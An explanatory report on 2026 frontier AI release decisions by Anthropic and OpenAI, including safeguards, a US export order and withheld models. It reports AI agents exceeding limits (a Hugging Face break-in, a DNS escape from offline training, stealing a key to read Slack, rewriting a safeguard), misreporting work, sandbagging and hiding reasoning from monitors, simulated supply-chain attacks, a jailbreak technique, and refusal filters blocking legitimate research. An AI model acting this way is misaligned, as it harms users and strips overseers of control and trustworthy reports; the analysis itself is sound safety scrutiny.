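Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model from the public "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its assessment under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misbehaving models and the automation of research, while a separate chapter dealt with hacking. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, though it admitted that late in testing it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

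Anthropic's leadership therefore went further than its written rules required. This is to its credit, but it also means the policy would not have stopped a general release if the leadership had wanted one. Like the hold on the first Claude in 2022, the decision is evidence that Anthropic's leaders were cautious, not that its reviewers had power. Anthropic's account of the decision doesn't name the people who made it.

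Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. It contributed up to $100 million in usage credits. It monitored the organisations' requests but didn't block any, because defenders also need to find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them. By June, it had extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The same newsletter cites a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. If so, restricted access had kept the model from criminals but hadn't limited it to defensive use.

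### Was it marketing?

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. A company can attract attention by announcing that its product is too dangerous to sell, and Anthropic had reason to impress investors, since it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing about eight weeks after the April announcement. The sceptics also argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

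Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that comparison flawed because some of the tests had used the early version of Mythos Preview and others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and estimated that the partners' version was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The index mostly measures skill at writing exploits.

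It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI still concluded that the danger was more than hype, because wide access would force defenders to fix flaws much faster.

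In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz defends the decision by contrasting it with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2. He argues that OpenAI didn't know what harm its model might do, while Anthropic could point to the specific danger that anyone with a credit card could have obtained zero-day exploits for nearly all important software.

Epoch AI and Mowshowitz show that the danger was real, but that doesn't settle Anthropic's motives. The company didn't start the publicity, since Fortune had revealed the model in March after a data leak. It also gave up public sales of its best model for nine weeks after the announcement. But it may have sacrificed less than it seems, because a wide release in April might have been difficult even without the safety concern. In June, Anthropic still lacked the computing capacity to make Fable 5 standard in its subscriptions. Most likely, Anthropic was genuinely worried and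 also benefited from saying so.

### One model under two names

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. If a classifier detects one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

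Anthropic exempts vetted users only from the safeguards that would interfere with their work. Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme that would give selected biology researchers the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking safeguards still on.

Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview had been in April, so the case for a public release depended entirely on the new safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them by moving staff from other teams. In April, it had planned to block clearly malicious requests on future public models, along with most high-risk requests that might have an innocent purpose, such as writing an exploit. By June, it was also blocking ambiguous requests, such as finding security flaws, and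 many that were probably harmless.

Anthropic reported that outsiders who were offered rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside tester tried harmful hacking requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial round of testing.

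Anthropic disclosed AISI's progress and launched anyway. A stricter reviewer might have waited to see whether AISI would succeed. As with ASL-3, Anthropic expected jailbreaks and relied on catching them early, so it tried to make them slow and expensive to produce. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management for research, who said Anthropic released Fable 5 when it did because it felt more confident in its safeguards. She also said it had wanted to make the model generally available "in a safe manner as soon as we could".

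To release the model sooner, Anthropic restricted it broadly. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, its new models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised biology models did. This skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Until Anthropic could separate dangerous requests from harmless ones more precisely, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

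The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but a biologist or a security engineer may have run into them every day. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, so someone with mostly biology questions had little reason to pay for it. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it.

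Another restriction covered help with developing advanced AI models. Anthropic at first planned to hide it, so that users wouldn't know when a weaker model had answered them. Anthropic said it was worried about the pace of AI development, but critics suspected it wanted to avoid helping competitors. According to the Center for AI Safety, the company reversed its position after a backlash from the AI community.

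### The order of June 12

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality.

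Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs an export licence for something. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. News Times reported that the laws he cited allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

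Applying these laws to the use of an AI model was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a question to a model and gets a reply. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

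Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction in his letter. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. It identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

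Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It later found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It warned that if governments recalled models over findings this narrow, no frontier developer could launch anything new.

The Center for AI Safety was less sympathetic. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards. The center argued that if people could easily get past those safeguards, the government had good reason to step in. This is right in principle, and Anthropic had little ground to object to the government taking its warnings seriously. But the argument depends on how much the jailbreak unlocked. If Anthropic described it accurately, the jailbreak Amazon found opened part of the precautionary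 margin around the dangerous abilities, but not the abilities themselves.

### The terms of return

The White House never presented the suspension as permanent. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would go "back into general release", according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

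Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On June 26, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use it, in a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations regained access. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day. Engadget cites a Financial Times report that Lutnick lifted the ban because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in its models.

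Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Their draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it.

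By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first of these measures. If so, the new classifier added little safety and somewhat inconvenienced programmers. The promises of early access and information may matter more, because they give the government a chance to object before the next launch instead of three days after it.

### The two decisions compared

Anthropic published far more about its decision than the government did. Its system card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long, and AISI published separate results for outsiders to compare with it. The government released neither its order nor its reasons, and the public could read Lutnick's letter only because Bloomberg published it on June 16. Anthropic said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".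 But officials had reportedly told the center earlier that month to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account of what it found.

Neither decision left much room for appeal. In April, Anthropic could choose its customers, and a company it turned away could not overrule it. In June, Anthropic could apply for a licence only from the department that had just imposed the restriction. Anthropic's account of the suspension describes tests, talks and a new classifier, but mentions neither a licence application nor a lawsuit. Some members of Congress questioned the order in a June 18 letter, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Ordinary customers had no say in either decision. Anthropic had told the government that officials should be able to block unsafe launches, but through a legal process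 that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic's April decision has had a more lasting effect on what the public can buy than the government's order. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public, and when it sold a successor to everyone, it limited the hacking functions to vetted users. The government's order cut off hundreds of millions of people from all of Fable 5, but only for 18 days, and the model came back with one more classifier.

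## GPT-6 Astra, 2026: work paused, then a launch with its cyber functions limited

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview even though its framework, unlike OpenAI's, did not require it to act on a model's hacking skill. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI warned that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached Critical, the higher of the two capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework. It paused some of its work, strengthened its safeguards and began releasing the model 27 days after the warning, with the most advanced hacking functions limited to vetted users.

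### From the July breach to the September launch

In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately paused all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on the latest models it planned to release.

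OpenAI announced the two-week pause on August 18, after its warning about Astra, but later wrote that the pause had followed the breach. The pause may therefore have had more to do with the breach than with Astra's test results.

Those results came in early August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking skill. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI treated the pause as a delay from the start, and by August 10 Axios was reporting that the company would eventually release the model.

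On August 18, many of the Astra runs and OpenAI's largest planned round of reinforcement learning were still on hold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company held back its larger runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter requirements for their training environment. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for a launch. The staged release began on September 3.

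OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had never announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how many weeks the safety work added.

### What Critical means

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

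OpenAI requires safeguards during development because a model with these skills could attack someone's computers on its own during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. Refusals and customer checks at launch would come too late to prevent that.

OpenAI tested for Critical skill by having Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts supplied the source code and common research tools, then monitored the work for safety without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had combined several previously unknown browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. The experts found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of the operating system from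 an ordinary user's account.

Other evidence was weaker. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers could use the model to endanger real systems, but reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

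OpenAI classified Astra as Critical based on its own experts' findings, which were more alarming than Irregular's result. Irregular's result could have been used to justify a lower classification. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out danger, and OpenAI had classified ChatGPT agent as High for a similar reason. By September, OpenAI was going further with Astra, claiming that the model actually had the dangerous skill.

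### What the review changed

OpenAI began running model-written code in more isolated environments and encrypted the saved copies of Astra. It also separated risky work from the internet and other internal networks, so that a break-in at one service would not give access to the rest. In a new internal test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets modelled on software in OpenAI's own systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. OpenAI has further barriers behind such software, but the result suggests that a single barrier would not have contained Astra for long.

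OpenAI also made its monitoring much broader. It had previously monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, detectors first inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

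OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varied widely. OpenAI also said that the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

New versions of Astra now have to pass an alignment check, which tests whether a model respects its instructions and limits, before OpenAI's staff can use them widely as coding agents. Versions that pass still start with a period of restricted access. These steps give reviewers a chance to stop a model long before launch, when the company has less to lose by listening to them.

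OpenAI extended a similar monitoring system to customers. It can pause or end a task when Astra seems to be exceeding its instructions, but it runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it acts. OpenAI warned users that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

It also trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Vetted defenders can apply for less restricted access, called Daybreak Blue. To decide which flaws to fix first, defenders need proof-of-concept exploits, code that shows an attack on a flaw would work. Astra completed only 2.4 percent of requests for such code by default, but 92 percent with Daybreak Blue.

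Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the advanced functions only to a small group of testers at launch, with Daybreak Blue to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded sales of defensive hacking tools as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. The restriction probably cost OpenAI less than it seems to, because the vetted organisations included customers it was eager to win.

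### Better conduct, weaker monitoring

The tests of Astra's conduct produced conflicting results. In every row below, a higher number is worse.

| Measure | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a blocked command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits system during a hacking test | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
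| Serious misconduct flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 | 34 |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Controlled the form or content of its written reasoning when told to | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed a restriction on its written reasoning in a separate test | AISI | 48% | 93% |

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI designed the test with the planted system. It gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and left a tempting shortcut in the surrounding software. Astra never attacked the shortcut, and solved 1.3 percent of the problems without it. But the test covered only two planted services, and OpenAI acknowledged that the absence of attacks didn't show that Astra would respect every limit.

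Some of Astra's mistakes in the simulated coding tasks were serious. In one task, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that prevented unreviewed code from going live. Such cases were very rare, but Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

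Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. In 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, the model wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo didn't consider Astra's low rate of misconduct substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

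Astra was also harder to monitor. It tended to write shorter reasoning and leave out details that would reveal misconduct. In one experiment, OpenAI told it to attack a planted system and mentioned that a monitor could see only its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. Monitors that could also see its actions still caught every attack. Astra also failed to hide the long reasoning that complicated tasks require.

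Monitors had more trouble with sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect secret sandbagging by Astra. This is a problem for safety reviews in general, because a capability test can rule out danger only if the model performs as well as it can. Still, Astra hid its sandbagging only when OpenAI told it to, and OpenAI had no evidence that Astra had deliberately failed the tests used in the review.

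### The UK tests

AISI tested Astra on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software that the target uses. It put the model in a simulated hacking exercise where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so nothing Astra did could harm a real system.

AISI's first results appeared in OpenAI's system card. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive their developers and made useful contributions to win their trust. When AISI forbade internet access more explicitly, Astra misbehaved in 2 of 500 runs. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

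On September 28, AISI announced that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. In the runs described in the system card, Astra's written reasoning often addressed which targets the exercise allowed, but the model then attacked others.

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that Astra was its best-aligned model. In OpenAI's test with the planted system, Sol misbehaved more than half the time and Astra never did, but AISI found Astra worse than its predecessors. Astra may have learned to avoid cheating within an exercise without learning to leave outsiders alone. Its greater skill may also explain part of the difference, since a better hacker succeeds at more of the attacks it attempts.

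Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes noticed mistakes in the environment. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the results are less worrying. When OpenAI launched the model, AISI was still running experiments to find out whether this was the case. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's favourable results.

### The case for releasing Astra

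OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a confidential report about the safeguards, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI has not published the report or described any disagreement between the group and the leaders.

OpenAI argued that Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to obey restrictions, that its safeguards were much stronger, and that defenders needed its help to fix flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI also tested the production safeguards it had in July and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. It treated the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer, so it could accept weaker monitoring if the model misbehaved less.

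OpenAI had begun strengthening its safeguards before the warning, which makes the short interval between the warning and the launch less damning. It had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February and improved its safeguards with each release. It started tightening security on its research systems after the July breach, before it knew how capable Astra was. Four private companies also tried to break the finished safeguards with more information than an ordinary attacker would have, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

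The schedule left outside reviewers little time. AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra during long tasks, and it published its comparison with OpenAI's earlier models 25 days after the launch. OpenAI could have waited for these results, since the safeguards were new and it had acknowledged no outside deadline. Anthropic had made a similar choice when it launched Claude Fable 5 while AISI was making progress towards a universal jailbreak.

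In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Socket, which sells software security, accuses OpenAI of giving a misleading picture. OpenAI's launch announcement emphasised Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol and left out the independent findings that undercut it. The seven-point safety overview that OpenAI published that day disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor but also omitted AISI's simulated attacks, so readers had to open the long system card to learn about them.

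Socket is right about the presentation, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a poor standard for judging whether its more powerful successor is safe, because it attacked off-limits systems in more than half of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI said it would not accept further losses in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models behave well, but it did not say what the limit was. Nick Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, also noted the decline, calling it "real" in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

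The August pauses are stronger evidence than the launch is that OpenAI's review somewhat constrained the company. They stopped work the company wanted to do, and some of it stayed on hold for weeks. However, OpenAI both wrote the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them.

On September 9, OpenAI revised the system card to stress the limits of its alignment tests, and it has promised to update its framework. It also kept extending Astra's uses. On September 29, one day after AISI's announcement, it added a section to the system card about dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Also in September, it held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

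## Two refusals in autumn 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's held models

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra went on the market, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to launch the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to the report, OpenAI did so because GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions and misreported its work. On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its safeguards against misuse weren't good enough.

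These decisions are the main exceptions to the pattern in which reviews change a launch without stopping it. OpenAI's decision is the closest to a cancellation on record, since the company skipped GPT-6.1 Astra and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

### What was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle complicated jobs in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, with little human help. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the safety team found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also misreported what it had and hadn't done. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

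The two faults are worse together. If an agent deletes the wrong files and admits it, the user can try to restore them, but if it reports falsely, the user may not find out until much later. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said that when many agents work together, their interactions could amplify a failure to respect limits and make it harder to detect. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

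Explaining the decision to the Journal, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI was struggling to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles could also teach it to act without permission, which may explain how a more capable model became less obedient. OpenAI said it would look for the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

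The press accounts don't identify who made the decision or whether anyone at OpenAI argued for launching. Still, Jain's public role and the Associated Press's report that researchers had voiced concerns suggest that safety staff had real influence. In 2024, OpenAI employees complained anonymously that the company had refused to give safety teams more time with GPT-4o, whereas this time the head of safety systems explained on the record why the company would not launch a model. The decision also fits OpenAI's May 2025 promise to consider blocking launches over deception and other bad behaviour.

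Outsiders had little public information to check OpenAI's decision against. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the decision but told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI had not publicly defined "scope" and "authorisation", its terms for the limits the model had broken. He thought such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Baronchelli noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

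Refusing was also easier for OpenAI because it had other models to sell. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers missed an upgrade but kept the product they had. OpenAI also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation, so the refusal held back only one model in the family.

### A separate pause in September

Three days before the Journal's report, OpenAI disclosed an incident that is easy to confuse with the GPT-6.1 decision. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to work offline during a training run reached a public chatbot by exploiting a weakness in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had taken further precautions. OpenAI said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint.

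OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the run. If the 30-minute limit OpenAI had announced with GPT-6 Astra applied here, they took about five times as long as allowed.

Bloomberg (2026) called the pause brief and gave no dates for it, but reported on November 17 that OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI could close the network gap that the incident exposed without changing the model, but the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were in the model itself. If OpenAI counted GPT-6.1 Astra among its most capable models, the pause may still have slowed work on it, because engineers need to run an agent with tools to test whether it respects limits.

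### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the Journal's report, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new Astra than they would have under the October plan.

OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes at length, contains several pieces of bad news. The hacking figures and the findings on permitted security work come from Infobae.

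| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Running its own code through recently disclosed Chrome flaws | Succeeded in 53.5 percent of attempts, up from 31.5 percent |
| Most tests of conduct, especially in agent work | About the same |
| Reporting obstacles it knew about | Left them out more often |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Worse at first, after which OpenAI adjusted its refusals |
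| Recognising that it is in a test | More signs of this |
| Evading monitors that read its written reasoning | Better at it in some tests |
| Helping with permitted security work | Less useful, under stricter refusals |

The third row matters most for judging the September decision. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it described its work to users. GPT-6.2 Astra was also worse than the model on sale at telling users about obstacles, and OpenAI released it while still investigating why. Leaving out an obstacle may be much less serious than lying about an action, and GPT-6.2 Astra may be a great improvement on the rejected model. But OpenAI's safety overview compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra, so readers can't tell how much the problem had been reduced.

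GPT-6.2 Astra's conduct within its limits looks better. If it roughly matched GPT-6 Astra on most tests of agent work, OpenAI had apparently reversed much of the decline it reported in September. Mowshowitz is less reassured. He argues that an equal score means safety is falling behind, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, and because the tasks become more demanding.

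He also suspects that the model sensed it was being tested and, consciously or not, did worse on some questions about dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's advanced biology tests showed almost no progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. SecureBio's results were mixed, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. His suspicion is reasonable, because OpenAI had admitted in September that it probably couldn't detect secret sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.1 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. But the results could also disagree because the tests were different.

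OpenAI classified both new models as Critical in cybersecurity. In tests by Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission, but it failed all 15 of the hardest challenges. Mowshowitz saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's results.

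GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public after finding that it met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems. In one of the tests, a model has to reduce the time needed to train a small language model, and Mowshowitz described the new model's gain on it as huge. The system card lists misleading accounts of experiments among the ways such a model could corrupt research, including research that later safety decisions depend on. Leaving out known obstacles is therefore a serious problem in this kind of work.

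In response, OpenAI made the models refuse more high-risk hacking requests by default, and admitted that this would obstruct some legitimate research. At launch, it planned to reduce those refusals only for Daybreak Red, a smaller group of defenders in its trusted-access programme that it approves separately. For internal work, it improved the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

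Most of these measures address hacking or the models' actions inside OpenAI. They would do less to protect a customer whose agent left a problem out of its report on a spreadsheet. OpenAI therefore relied mainly on the model's improved behavior, as it had with GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI also lost ground to its competitors before GPT-6.2 Astra arrived. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at a lower price per token. On that index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 but behind Fable 5.2 at 65. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored, so the competitive effect of refusing it is impossible to calculate.

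The new model also had commercial advantages. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised a score 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra's on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and the company cut its prices for input and output by 20 percent. It launched the model eight days after Fable 5.2 came out and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI had good reasons not to wait until it understood why the model was leaving obstacles out, though the timing doesn't prove that it hurried.

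### Anthropic's three delays

In his second essay on slowing AI development, published eleven days after Anthropic's stock-market listing, Amodei described three delays. News reports sometimes confused them with one another. Johnson, for example, said the six-week delay applied to the release of a finished model, but it applies to the training of the next one.

| Decision | Stated reason | When it ends |
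|---|---|---|
| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | Classifiers against misuse fell short of Anthropic's standard | When the classifiers improve, with no date |
| Limited internal use of one frontier model | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | No date given, and possibly over already |
| Later start for training the next model | Better alignment and protection of the weights | January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied |

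Only the pause in general release resembles a refusal to launch. Amodei didn't name the models or say how badly the classifiers had done, only that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had apparently raised its requirements as its models improved, as an if-then rule should require. But a company that keeps its standard private can lower it without outsiders noticing.

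Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the essay, so the pause seems to cover newer models. Anthropic still had a leading product to sell, as OpenAI did when it rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause applies only to general release, so Anthropic could still offer the models to vetted customers, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview in April. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Anthropic has ended the pause.

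The limits on internal use are unusual because they applied to Anthropic's own employees. Classifiers that block customers' requests don't stop a model from taking unauthorised actions during research, so Anthropic kept testing the model and strengthened its monitoring and controls before allowing full use. Amodei described this delay in the past tense but didn't say how long it lasted.

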